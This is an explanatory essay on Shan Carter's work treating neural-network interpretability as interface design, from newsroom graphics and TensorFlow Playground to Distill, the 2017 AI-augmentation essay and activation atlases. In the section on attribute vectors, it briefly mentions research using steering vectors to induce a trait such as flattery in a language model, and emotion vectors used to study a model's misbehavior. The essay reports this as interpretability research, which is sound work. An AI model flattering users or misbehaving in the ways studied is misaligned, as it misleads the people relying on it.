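# Shan Carter on interpretability as interface design for human understanding

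## Newsroom graphics, interactive explanation and the founding of Distill (to early 2017)

Shan Carter is a software engineer and former newspaper graphics editor. He treats understanding a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, as partly a problem of interface design. "Interface" here means the representations and operations through which a person works and thinks, not only the look of a screen. This view applies mainly to interpretability, research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. Carter has published almost all of this work with co-authors and has said little in public about AI safety, so it matters who wrote or built each piece.

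Carter studied economics, worked on his college paper and then at several California newspapers, and joined The New York Times in about 2006, by his own account in the Data Stories podcast interview *NYT Graphics and D3 with Mike Bostock and Shan Carter* (apparently from spring 2013). He had no journalism degree and learned on the job; his mother was a graphic designer. By December 2016 he was at Google, where FlowingData's *Handwriting with a neural network* (2016) placed him and his team in "Google Brain and Cloud". In March 2017 he signed the launch announcement *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017) as a software engineer at Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group. By March 2025 he had joined the AI company Anthropic and was one of 27 co-authors on a paper about how language models compute their outputs (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

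### Graphics at The New York Times

The Times graphics department had close to 30 people when Carter described it on Data Stories. He and Mike Bostock worked from San Francisco, mostly on interactive graphics for the website. Bostock had created D3, a programming library that ties data to the shapes on a web page.

Before the 2012 presidential election the two of them made *512 Paths to the White House*. Nine states were in doubt and each could go to either party, which gave 512 (2⁹) possible combinations. Carter recalled being frustrated by the scenarios then in circulation, because he would see four of them, then somebody else's, and lose track. He set out to look at all of them. His first version had buttons and a line of text but no picture.

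The published graphic is a tree in which each level stands for one state and each fork splits on which party wins it. A complete tree has 512 tips, and a reader learns very little from it. In OpenNews' *The NYT’s Visual Election Outcome Explorer*, Bostock credits Carter with the idea that made the design work, which was to collapse everything below the point where a candidate reaches 270 electoral votes into a single "decision" node. If Obama took Florida and Ohio, for instance, he had already won, so the rest of that branch could be removed. Carter also thought of writing out the highlighted path as an ordinary sentence, and Bostock found that the sentence explained how the whole graphic worked. The pruned tree covers the same 512 outcomes as a list would, but only the tree lets a reader see at a glance which states matter most.

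Carter preferred to find such forms by building them. In May 2012 a Times colleague posted Carter's sketches for that year's electoral map in chartsnthings' *Shan Carter (and an army of others) share some sketches* (2012). The sketches begin with distorted maps of the country, shrink the geography step by step, and end with "bins" of states. Carter mostly worked with real data in the page's own code, and the post quotes him as saying that "mockups are for suckers". He told Data Stories that the department had a saying, which he thought came from his colleague Amanda Cox, that it is easier to make a thousand graphics and pick the best than to make the best one first.

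His remarks about readers in that interview bear most directly on his later work. He considered time spent learning how to use a graphic wasted, but time spent understanding it worthwhile, because a complicated chart form can convey a more complex understanding of the data. He therefore looked for complaints about confusing buttons and sliders. He wanted readers to respond to an insight in the data rather than merely admire the technique. Bostock added that the static view of a graphic should convey all the important points, with interaction providing more depth.

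### A network the reader can change

An explorable explanation lets the reader change the example and see the result. The phrase comes from the title of a 2011 essay by Bret Victor, a designer of interactive media. *512 Paths* nearly fits this description, because the graphic prunes its tree again when a reader switches Virginia from one party to the other. Neural networks suit the form even better because a small one can run inside the web page that explains it.

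Carter and four Google colleagues built such a page, TensorFlow Playground, for people who wanted a feel for neural networks without writing code. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that comes to

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

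where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the constant, and a, the neuron's output, is its activation. The function f might be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Neurons that compute side by side form a layer, and the next layer takes their activations as its inputs. Training means adjusting the weights. The program compares the network's outputs with the right answers, works out a single number for the error, called the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that should reduce it. The learning rate sets how large the shift is.

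In the Playground's classification tasks, each example is a dot in a square, with x₁ and x₂ as its coordinates, and the network classifies it into one of two groups. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes what the user sees after pressing "play". Curves between the neurons show the weights by thickness and color, a graph plots the loss, and a large heatmap at the right shows the network's output for every point in the square. The new feature was a small heatmap inside every neuron, showing that neuron's activation for every point. Suppose the task is to separate dots near the center from dots farther out. Neurons in the first layer divide the square along roughly straight lines, because a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can only produce a straight boundary. In later layers the heatmaps become curved and closed, and a viewer can follow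 how the network combines the lines into a ring.

The user can change the data (four artificial sets, the hardest of them two interleaved spirals), the noise in it, the number of layers and of neurons in each, the function f, the learning rate, the number of examples per training step, and a penalty on large weights. The user can also feed in combinations such as x₁² or x₁x₂, which shows that the ring problem was difficult because of how it was represented. Given x₁² and x₂² as inputs, a single neuron can solve it, because the line it draws using those two quantities is a circle or an ellipse in the original square.

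Failures are just as visible. In one example from the paper, several neurons in the first layer have heatmaps that already match the final answer, so the user can see that the later layers are redundant. In another, the learning rate is at its maximum, and the network has learned nothing after many passes through the data. The lines representing its weights have grown thick, and its heatmaps are harsh blocks of color. Smilkov and colleagues used the standard definition of direct manipulation, under which changes should be "rapid, incremental and reversible", and gave the page the tagline "You can't break it. We promise." The web address also records every setting, so a teacher can send a class a link to an exact configuration.

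Their evidence that this builds intuition is anecdotal. Onlookers laughed and gasped as a network failed on the spirals, and people on Reddit competed to solve them. Nobody measured what users had learned. The Playground's adoption is easier to show. According to *GAN Lab* (2018), Google used it in an internal machine learning course, which it then opened to the public. *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) describes a quantum version modeled on it.

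The display also depends on the network having only two inputs. Every possible input then fits in one small square, so a heatmap can show a neuron's full behavior. Real networks have many more inputs. A color photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, for example, has 30,000, which can't be plotted this way, so larger networks need another way to show what a neuron does.

### From explaining a method to inspecting a model

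*Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network*, published in December 2016, was an early attempt at this. Carter, Ha and colleagues (2016) tried several ways of examining a network that continues a line of handwriting stroke by stroke. They wanted to find out what this particular trained model had learned, whereas the Playground shows how networks behave in general.

In the first experiment, the model generates handwriting. The output looks plausible but is mostly gibberish, and a single sample is hard to interpret. Each stroke is partly random, so an odd squiggle may come from a flaw in the model or from bad luck. The next experiment therefore draws 50 of the strokes the model could have produced at each point, in green where they veer to the right of the actual path and orange where they veer to the left. The strokes bunch together in some places and fan out in others, or split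 in two, for example where the pen could be starting an "a" or a "g". The same display works on a line that a person wrote, and shows where the model would have moved the pen at each moment.

The article then examines the model's 500 memory cells, which carry information from one stroke to the next. A large grid shows their activations, with one row per cell and one column per segment of the pen's path. Clicking on a row colors the handwriting by that cell's activation. The grid is hard to read when the rows are in arbitrary order. Sorting them to put cells with similar behavior together changes only the display, not the model, but it reveals some structure. Cells 11 to 70 seem sensitive to the direction and curve of the stroke, cell 494 seems to predict whether the pen is about to lift, and the cells around 136 and 236 seem to follow horizontal and vertical position.

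These labels came from looking at patterns, without tests such as switching a cell off to see whether the pen still lifted, and the article qualifies them with "seem". It also reports that the cells appear to work in groups, which is a reason to distrust interpreting them one at a time. Both problems recur in the study of larger networks.

According to the credits, Carter wrote the article and made the interactive experiments with sampled strokes in its first part. David Ha made the model and got it to run in a browser. Ian Johnson made the diagrams of the cells, using core ideas from Chris Olah, a Google Brain researcher already known for illustrated essays on neural networks. Carter's own experiments therefore show the model's possible outputs rather than its inner workings, but his conclusion goes further. He argues that machine learning models deserve their reputation as black boxes,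 but that part of this reputation comes from the programming environments people have confined them to. Putting the model in the same environment as the interface makes richer ways of working with it possible, including "using machine learning to augment humans", a theme Carter took up at length with Michael Nielsen a year later.

### "Research Debt"

Olah and Carter had already worked together in 2016 on an article with an interactive diagram of a network with external memory. On March 22, 2017, they published *Research Debt*, a general argument for this kind of work. Olah wrote most of it and Carter illustrated it, so it is weak evidence of Carter's detailed opinions. Olah has described the central idea as his answer to private doubts about whether explaining other people's discoveries was legitimate work for a researcher.

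Programmers call it technical debt when software written quickly causes trouble later. The essay defines research debt as what builds up when researchers publish ideas and never digest them. Newcomers then face a long climb before they can contribute, and people see the climb as a rite of passage even though much of it is avoidable.

The reasoning rests on interpretive labor, the energy that goes into getting an idea across, which explainer and audience can divide between them in different ways. If the explainer spends a and each of N readers spends b, the total is

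a + bN

Suppose a researcher takes 10 hours to write up an idea and each of 100 readers needs 2 hours to understand it. Together they spend 210 hours. If the researcher spends another 40 hours improving the explanation and each reader then needs only 1 hour, the total falls to 150 hours. With only 20 readers, the same extra work would raise the total from 50 hours to 70. Improving an explanation saves time overall when the extra work takes less time than it saves all readers combined, and that combined saving is large for widely read work. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so, as the essay points out, saving each of them one second saves about 30 hours in total.

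The formula doesn't show that the explainer bears all of a while the savings go to strangers. *Research Debt* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Olah and Carter argue that many people would like to do this work, but it has no career path and colleagues do not see it as a real research contribution. They base this on their experience of the field, not on a survey. They add that everyone in a research community both reads and writes, so the effort of keeping up grows with every new member until people specialize to cope and the field fragments.

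The essay comes closest to the view associated with Carter when it says that developing good abstractions, notations and visualizations "is improving the user interfaces for ideas". These tools help experts as well as newcomers, because experts go on thinking with the same notation. Multiplication, for example, is harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic numerals. A good explanation therefore often requires changing the idea itself, which the essay warns can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

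### What Distill was for

Distill, the journal that Olah and Carter launched two days before the essay appeared, was meant to change the incentives. Carter and Olah wrote in the announcement that none of machine learning's many conferences and journals was dedicated to interactive explanation, and that the traditional ones could not publish interactive diagrams. As a result, they argued, significant work did not count as a "real academic contribution", and the people who did it lacked academic support. The project was to include a journal, prizes for outstanding work (Olah pledged $25,000 toward them) and tools for making interactive articles. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research were partners in the launch. Mohamed and King (2017), in DeepMind's post *Distill*, gave much the same reason for backing it, that clear communication lets researchers build on one another's findings.

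Carter was a founding editor of Distill. Michael Nielsen (2017), in a third launch post also titled *Distill*, named him and Olah as "the key people behind the overall vision and execution" and said they would help authors with the visual and interactive parts of their articles. Nielsen, a member of the steering committee, also explained that Distill had the registration numbers and indexing of an ordinary journal so that authors would get credit. He hoped that readers would work directly with models, change them and try out hypotheses, and that an article might one day be a place to do exploratory research. At launch, though, the journal carried mostly expository pieces, including the handwriting article. It went on hiatus in 2021.

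### Whether readers use it

All of this assumes that readers will use the controls, and many do not. The New York Times has reported that only a fraction of its readers interact with anything beyond the static page, and has suggested that designers move away from interactivity. Carter's own graphics had this problem too. Bostock told Data Stories that many people who praised *512 Paths* clearly hadn't realized it was interactive, which he blamed partly on the pale buttons. Neither he nor Carter had usage data at the time. In the earlier calculation, if the hour saved depends on moving a slider and only one reader in ten moves it, 40 extra hours of work save the 100 readers a total of 10 hours.

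Under Bostock's rule about the static view, a reader who never clicks still gets the main point. There is some evidence that interaction helps those who do click. Fred Hohman, who reviewed the research on interactive articles in 2020 with Matthew Conlen and others, told Storybench that the techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention" over reading alone. Much of the support is indirect and comes from classroom and laboratory studies of individual elements, which found that learners do better with words and pictures than with either alone, and better when material comes in segments. Few studies have examined whole interactive articles read by people who found them on their own. In *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen (2021) gives this gap as one reason authors get so little guidance on design, and adds that the articles are difficult and costly to produce.

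The best recent test is of a tool closer to the Playground than to an article. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that runs GPT-2, an early language model, in the browser. Users type their own text, adjust how the model picks the next word, and inspect each stage of the calculation. In a study of 90 participants, which the designers ran themselves, those given the tool understood the material better than those given a blog post or a video, and the difference was statistically significant. But people in a study use what they are given, so the result shows how interaction can help those who engage, not how many readers would, though more than 490,000 people have visited the tool. Cho and colleagues also criticize Distill-style articles for giving readers too little to do, since most follow a fixed storyline and don't let readers change the input freely.

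Carter told Data Stories that elections had suited exploratory graphics at the Times because the whole country was already interested in the data. Few newspaper subjects attract that much interest, but a researcher who needs to know why a model goes wrong has the same kind of interest and will put up with a difficult chart. Smilkov and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether small "research playgrounds" could give insights to researchers as well as students. The obstacle, they wrote, was that new research often needs more data and computing power than a browser offers.

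## The 2017 essay on using AI to extend human thought

In December 2017 Distill published *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, a long essay on the theme that had closed Carter's handwriting article. Carter and Nielsen (2017) argue that AI systems can help people invent new ways of thinking, and that this depends on interface design at least as much as on training better models. Nielsen drafted the text, so the wording is mostly his, but he and Carter developed the ideas together in conversation. Carter built the interactive diagrams with considerable input from Nielsen.

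The essay starts with the question of what computers are for. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate artillery firing tables, and other early machines did similar work. An operator fed in a problem and waited for the answer. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed that people instead work with a computer in real time and use it to extend their problem-solving. This idea, called intelligence augmentation (IA), shaped much of modern personal computing through Alan Kay at Xerox PARC and Steve Jobs at Apple.

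Intelligence augmentation (IA) has often competed with AI for money and researchers. AI researchers tend to define problems as matching or beating human performance at tasks such as playing Go or recognizing speech, whereas IA researchers want people and machines to do better together. Carter and Nielsen propose combining the two in a field called artificial intelligence augmentation (AIA), which uses AI systems to develop new methods of augmentation.

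### Taking over a task or changing how people think

Carter and Nielsen use the term "cognitive outsourcing" for handing part of one's thinking to a computer, as when a Go player asks it for the best move in a position. The player gets a better move but otherwise thinks as before.

Their alternative is cognitive transformation, which changes what people think with. People invented the words, maps, graphs and algebra they reason with, and the essay calls such inventions cognitive technologies. In 1637 Descartes showed how to express geometry as algebra and algebra as geometry, which gave mathematicians new ways to think about both. Software can do the same on a smaller scale. A practiced Photoshop user thinks of applying the clone stamp to a particular layer, which nobody could have thought before programs had layers and clone stamps.

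Such a user first meets the operation as a control on the screen and, with practice, starts to plan in terms of it. Carter and Nielsen call this internalizing the operation. Their whole case depends on this step, because an operation that users never internalize saves them labor but doesn't change how they think. They accept that outsourcing matters too, but they consider transformation the deeper aim. They think it is worth pursuing even if machines come to exceed people at most mental tasks, much as people still enjoy learning chess.

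### How the font tool works

Their main example is a tool for designing letters that runs in the reader's browser. A letter drawn on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe, one for each pixel. The tool uses a neural network, trained by James Wexler, to produce all 4,096 from only 40. These 40 numbers, called latent variables, make up the font's latent vector, and changing them changes the font.

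The network learned from more than 50,000 fonts that Erik Bernhardsson had collected from the web. Training adjusted its weights until it could closely copy any font in the collection, given the right 40 numbers. Forty numbers are far too few to store each pixel separately, so the network had to learn regularities in how letters look. It can therefore also draw plausible fonts that were not in the collection, though it does so imperfectly, and many of its fonts lack the tail on the capital Q.

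To make a tool for boldness, the user supplies some bold fonts and some that are not bold. The program averages the latent vectors of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

b = (mean of the bold examples) − (mean of the non-bold examples)

The result, b, is the bolding vector, an example of an attribute vector. Larsen and colleagues had introduced the technique in 2016. To change the weight of a font with latent vector z, the program computes

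z′ = z + t·b

and has the network draw the letter for z′. The number t, which the user sets with a slider, controls how bold the letter becomes.

Suppose there were two latent variables instead of 40. Two bold fonts sit at (4, 1) and (6, 3), so their mean is (5, 2). Two non-bold fonts at (1, 2) and (3, 0) have the mean (2, 1). The bolding vector is then (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). For a new font at (1, 4), setting t to 0.5 gives (2.5, 4.5), a somewhat bolder version, and setting it to 1 gives (4, 5), a bolder one still. A negative t makes the letter lighter. (In the real model all latent vectors must have the same length, so the program uses a slightly more complicated form of addition.)

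Carter and Nielsen used the same procedure to make vectors for italics and narrowness, and readers can make their own by dragging five to ten serif fonts into one box and as many sans-serif fonts into another. This lets designers define a quality by example when they can't define it in words or code.

### What the bolding vector captured

Professional designers thicken some parts of a letter more than others when they make it bold. In Carter and Nielsen's example from the typeface Georgia, bolding hardly changes the letter's left stroke and makes the right stroke much thicker, but only on one side. The letter's height stays the same. The more obvious method, adding pixels around all the edges, makes a letter taller and soon fills in the small enclosed space at the top of a capital A, which makes it harder to read. The font tool preserves this space by moving the A's crossbar down and thickening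 the inside of the strokes more slowly than the outside. The network inferred this rule from fonts whose designers had followed it.

The tool also makes mistakes. As the user increases the weight, the edges of the letters become rough and the serifs start to disappear. Carter and Nielsen also cite a more troubling case that Tom White found in models of faces. Adding a "smile vector" made faces look more feminine as well as happier, because women in the training data were smiling more often than men.

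If 70% of the smiling examples and 40% of the unsmiling ones are women, and the effects of smiling and gender simply add up, the difference between the two averages contains the smile plus 0.3 (0.7 − 0.4) of the shift from a typical male face to a typical female one. Using the same share of women in both groups would remove the gender shift, but only someone who had noticed the problem would think to do so. Carter and Nielsen make this point, and add that it was unclear how anyone could be sure of finding every such bias. They attribute the flaws in the letters to the generative model, though an imbalance in the example fonts could also make serifs vanish.

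### Attribute vectors after 2017

Carter and Nielsen did not expect attribute vectors to last. A single vector moves every font by the same amount in the same direction, yet designers embolden serif and sans-serif fonts by quite different rules. They thought much better methods would arrive within a few years, such as a second network trained to convert any plain font's latent vector into the latent vector of its bold version. But they expected the style of interface to survive, with people controlling high-level qualities that they may have defined themselves.

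For making images, this was roughly right. People now mostly describe the change they want in words. But language model researchers have been using such vectors for years. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, partway through its computation, to change how it behaves. One common way to find a steering vector is almost the same as the font tool's method. The Decoder's *persona vectors allow anthropic to steer language model behaviors* describes an example from 2025. Anthropic's researchers compared a model's activations when it showed a trait, such as flattery, with its activations when it did not, and then inserted the resulting vector to produce more of the trait.

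The method was still widely used in late 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) count steering vectors among the few kinds of tool on which most interpretability work depends. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that the output of a single neuron, which needs no examples or training, steers a model about as well as trained methods do. That could make the averaging step unnecessary, but steering would still involve adding a fixed vector. So the prediction failed for this use, although written instructions often control a language model better than a vector does.

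The smile problem also persists. Anthropic used "emotion vectors" to study misbehavior in its model Claude Mythos Preview. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) asks whether such vectors represent something like an emotion or just the kind of situation the model is in. Frightened characters usually appear in dangerous scenes, so a difference of averages can't separate the fear from the danger unless the examples separate them.

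### Why a good interface may look strange

Carter and Nielsen want interfaces for deep tasks to be built on the most important principles of their subject, so that people who learn to use them also learn those principles. They expect such an interface to look strange at first because it shows relationships nobody has seen before. Designers usually want an interface to be user-friendly, meaning that a novice can use it at once. Carter and Nielsen think this is fine for mundane tasks, but that a user-friendly interface can't show people anything surprising about the subject because it consists of familiar elements in familiar arrangements.

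The essay's best example comes from physics. In the 1940s Richard Feynman, Julian Schwinger and Shin'ichirō Tomonaga each worked out a theory of how light and matter interact. Schwinger and Tomonaga used conventional algebra, while Feynman drew diagrams. At a workshop in 1948 Schwinger won immediate acclaim, but Feynman mystified the audience. The versions turned out to be mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found the diagrams more powerful to work with. Schwinger's students at Harvard seemed to be at a disadvantage without the diagrams, and other physicists suspected the students of using them in secret.

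Like the comparison of Roman and Arabic numerals in *Research Debt*, the example of Feynman diagrams shows how much notation matters. It also shows that first impressions are a poor guide to which notation is better. It is weaker evidence that strangeness is a sign of quality, because Feynman diagrams are famous for having succeeded, while baffling notations that failed are forgotten. Carter and Nielsen say that strangeness for its own sake is useless, but they give designers no way to tell it from useful strangeness in advance. Carter's remarks to Data Stories about readers' time are more practical, since they separate effort spent on the controls from effort spent on the subject.

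The font tool falls short of this standard, as its makers admit. Moving the slider lowers the crossbar of an A, but the user may not notice, and the tool never shows them the principle of preserving enclosed space, which stays implicit in the network's weights. Carter and Nielsen would have preferred a model that could identify the important principles it had learned and show them in the interface, where people could work with them. They thought this was a long way off. Until then, a user may get good bold letters without learning anything about boldness, in which case they are still outsourcing the work to the tool. Their argument about creative tools thus leads to interpretability, because someone has to find what a model has learned before an interface can show it.

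### Whether such tools produce clichés

An interface of this kind limits the user to plausible results. Another of the essay's examples is a system that Zhu and colleagues built in 2016. The user sketches a few strokes, and the program searches latent space for a point whose image fits the strokes without changing the current image much. This can turn a rough outline into a realistic shoe. Zhu and colleagues saw the limit as a benefit, since an amateur's edits in Photoshop usually make a picture look fake immediately. But a tool that allows only natural-looking shoes might also prevent the user from designing a really new one.

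Carter and Nielsen answer by dividing creative work roughly into two kinds. Most of what a type designer does is skilled recombination of existing practice, and the restriction does little harm to that. The objection is stronger for work that introduces new principles, as Picasso's and Monet's did, and there they concede much of it. The shoe-sketching system uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, and a perfectly trained GAN would only reproduce the range of images it had learned from.

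They see several ways around this problem. Artists were already getting interesting results from imperfect GANs, and designers could add operations that deliberately lead away from probable images. A user can also supply input unlike anything in the network's training data. Pix2pix, a program that turns outlines into pictures, had trained on ordinary cats, and when someone drew a spiral, it produced a spiral cat. A strong enough model might also contain ideas that people have not had yet. For example, exploring a model trained only on paintings from before cubism might lead to cubism. In 2017 this last suggestion was speculation, as they acknowledged.

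Later evidence on whether AI makes people's work more alike is mixed and comes mostly from chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that essays by students who could use AI were no more alike than essays by students who could not. An earlier experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that AI made individual pieces more creative but the whole set less diverse. Neither study tested a tool in which people move through a latent space.

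### Whether users learn anything

The essay includes no study of users. Carter and Nielsen write that the long-term test is whether creators widely use such tools, artists develop new styles with them, and scientists reach understanding they could not have reached otherwise. Wide use alone would be a poor test, because people also adopt tools that do their thinking for them. It would be better to test what users can do after the tool is taken away.

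Several teams have now done this with AI assistants. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which analyzed 585 people, participants who had been given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. The loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The test came immediately, so it can't show how long the loss lasts.

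Contractor and Reyes got the opposite overall result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen part of the group was allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later the gap was 3.9 points. The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement, because a chatbot can explain gene editing to someone who knows nothing about it, while adults working on fractions mainly need practice.

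In both experiments, people who worked with the AI did better afterwards than people who had it do the work. This fits at least a modest version of the distinction between transformation and outsourcing. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and keener students may have chosen differently. In the student experiment, only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, purely delegated.

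Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning people to interfaces. Their 704 participants practiced fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Having the assistant did not significantly lower scores on a later unaided test. After each problem, some participants also saw a short description of how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. This roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer. It also raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half, though that estimate is imprecise and barely significant. A scheme that awarded more points for using less help had no clear effect on either outcome. Changing what people saw on the screen, while keeping the same assistant, therefore changed how they used it and apparently how much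 they learned.

Carter and Nielsen had in mind giving people new concepts to think with, which none of these experiments did. The closest test comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play far better than any person. They searched its activations for vectors that scored higher along the line of play it preferred than along inferior lines. They kept the vectors that helped another AI system learn and that carried information missing from human games. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each one.

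Four leading grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). The study had four players and no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from differences between the puzzles. The players learned the ideas from examples alone, because Schut and colleagues found it hard to name any of the concepts without oversimplifying it.

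## Interfaces for seeing inside an image classifier (2018 to 2019)

The researchers who taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters used example positions because the ideas were hard to name. In 2018, a group at Google that included Carter had faced the same difficulty with a network that recognizes photographs, and they also chose to show what the network had learned instead of describing it.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of interfaces for following how GoogLeNet classifies a single picture. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, won a major image recognition contest in 2014 and sorts pictures into 1,000 classes such as "snorkel" and "frying pan". *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps what whole layers of the same network detect. Both articles appeared in Distill.

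Carter played a supporting role in the 2018 work, which grew out of demonstrations Alexander Mordvintsev made in 2015. Chris Olah generalized these demonstrations and combined them with other techniques. Arvind Satyanarayan built most of the final interfaces with "extensive design input and polish" from Carter, who also contributed to the text that Satyanarayan and Olah wrote.

### Pictures in place of neuron numbers

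An image network runs the same detectors at every position of a picture, so a layer's activations form a three-dimensional block, which Olah and colleagues call a cube. Two dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, or detector. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels, for example, has 98,000 neurons. An interface can show these neurons one at a time, or group them by position or channel.

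The raw numbers mean nothing to a person. In a Google post with the same title as the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) give the example "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which doesn't help even an expert. The Playground's heatmaps don't work for photographs, so the team used feature visualization, which produces a picture that strongly excites a chosen neuron. The program starts with random noise, works out how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly that way, and repeats. The result usually looks like noise unless researchers add constraints, such as requiring the picture to still excite the neuron after a small shift or rotation.

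A semantic dictionary pairs each activation with the picture for its neuron and sorts the pairs by activation size. For one spot in a photograph of a Labrador, the top entries might show a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur.

Olah and colleagues left these entries as pictures because they thought words would lose too much information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ear is and what surrounds it, and labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Some familiar sights have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might also learn concepts that people don't have. These are good reasons to use pictures, but a picture also needs interpreting, and two people may see different things in it.

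### How the interface changed the method

A semantic dictionary shows what the network detected but not whether it mattered. For that the team used attribution, an estimate of how much one part of a network contributed to another part or to the output. They chose a simple version:

attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output would rise if the activation rose a little. Suppose the floppy-ear detector has an activation of 4, and each extra unit would add 0.5 to the score for "Labrador retriever". Its attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A grass detector with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.05 has an attribution of only 0.5, although it is more active. A pointed-ear detector with an activation of 1 and a gradient of −0.8 has an attribution of −0.8, so it counts against the Labrador label.

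At the time, researchers mostly displayed attribution as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most for one class. Olah and colleagues objected that a single pixel means little alone and that its influence changes with brightness or contrast. They instead calculated whether the idea detected at a position, such as an ear, had mattered, and did so for all 1,000 classes at once. When a user points at part of one hidden layer, the interface also shows which parts of other hidden layers contributed to it or drew on it. The interface calculates this in the same way, but uses a later neuron's activation in place of the final score.

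The team presents this layer-to-layer attribution as a prime example of interface design leading to a more general technique. Researchers could have calculated it earlier, but without pictures for the hidden neurons, they would not have known what the result meant. This is the team's own account of how the idea arose, and Carter was one of seven authors. Still, it supports his view of interfaces more specifically than anything in his 2017 essay with Nielsen, because a display led researchers to a new question about the network.

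### Reducing thousands of neurons to a few groups

Tens of thousands of neurons are too many to look at, and even hundreds of channels are a lot. Viewers also need both channels and positions to see which detectors fired where. To address this, the team used matrix factorization, a family of methods for approximating a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns.

The program flattens the cube into a table with one row per position and one column per channel. It then looks for a small number of groups, each with a map of where the group is active and a list of how much of each channel it contains. In the example above, the table has 196 rows and 500 columns, or 98,000 numbers. Six groups need 6 × (196 + 500) = 4,176 numbers. The user might see one group for the dog's ears, another for its snout and another for the background, each with its own picture.

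The approximation loses information, and the designer decides what to keep. Factorizing the activations favors what the network detected, factorizing the gradients favors what would change its answer, and factorizing the attributions favors what caused the answer it gave. Olah and colleagues required all the numbers in the groups to be zero or positive. This made the approximation less efficient, but in their experience the groups were easier to interpret. The program also has to calculate new groups for each image.

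Satyanarayan and Olah organized all these choices into a system they call a grammar. Each element of an interface displays some content, such as activations or attributions, in some style, such as feature visualizations or an ordinary chart. The content belongs to a layer, which the designer divides into neurons, positions, channels or groups. The designer can also filter the content or carry it over to another layer. One of their interfaces shows why the network scored one class higher than another for a photograph of a dog and a cat. It displays a picture for each channel in a middle layer that has high attribution to either class, and a heatmap of a channel's activations when the user points at that channel. Changing any one of these choices gives a different interface, so a designer can explore the alternatives methodically.

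### The Activation Atlas

These interfaces explain one photograph at a time. Looking at every neuron separately would cover the whole network, but neurons rarely act alone. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal much less about English than its words do. Carter made the same comparison in a Verge report, which gotcha! reposted as *A new tool from Google and OpenAI...*. He said that earlier research had shown the letters and that the atlas was closer to a dictionary.

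Carter wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments. Ian Johnson inspired the original idea, Zan Armstrong helped with the diagrams and writing, and Ludwig Schubert did the numerical tests described below. Olah, who had moved to OpenAI, made what the credits call "essential technical contributions" to the article and wrote substantial parts of it.

To make an atlas of one layer, the program runs a million random training images through the network. From each image it takes the activations of all channels at one random position away from the edges, which gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each. An algorithm called UMAP places each list as a dot on a flat map, with similar lists near each other. The program then lays a grid over the map, averages the lists within each cell, and makes a feature visualization of the average. It also labels each cell with the class that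 its activations support most, using the same attribution method as before.

Visualizing an average takes a change to the method. Let v be the average list of activations and h the list that a candidate picture produces. The usual goal is to maximize the dot product h·v, which grows when h points in the same direction as v but also when h simply gets larger. Carter and colleagues maximized

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

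which equals the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. Suppose there are two channels and v is (1, 0), so the picture should excite only the first. One candidate produces (10, 10) and another (8, 1). The dot products are 10 and 8, which favors the candidate that excites the wrong channel just as much as the right one. With n = 2 the scores are 5 and about 7.9, and the better match wins.

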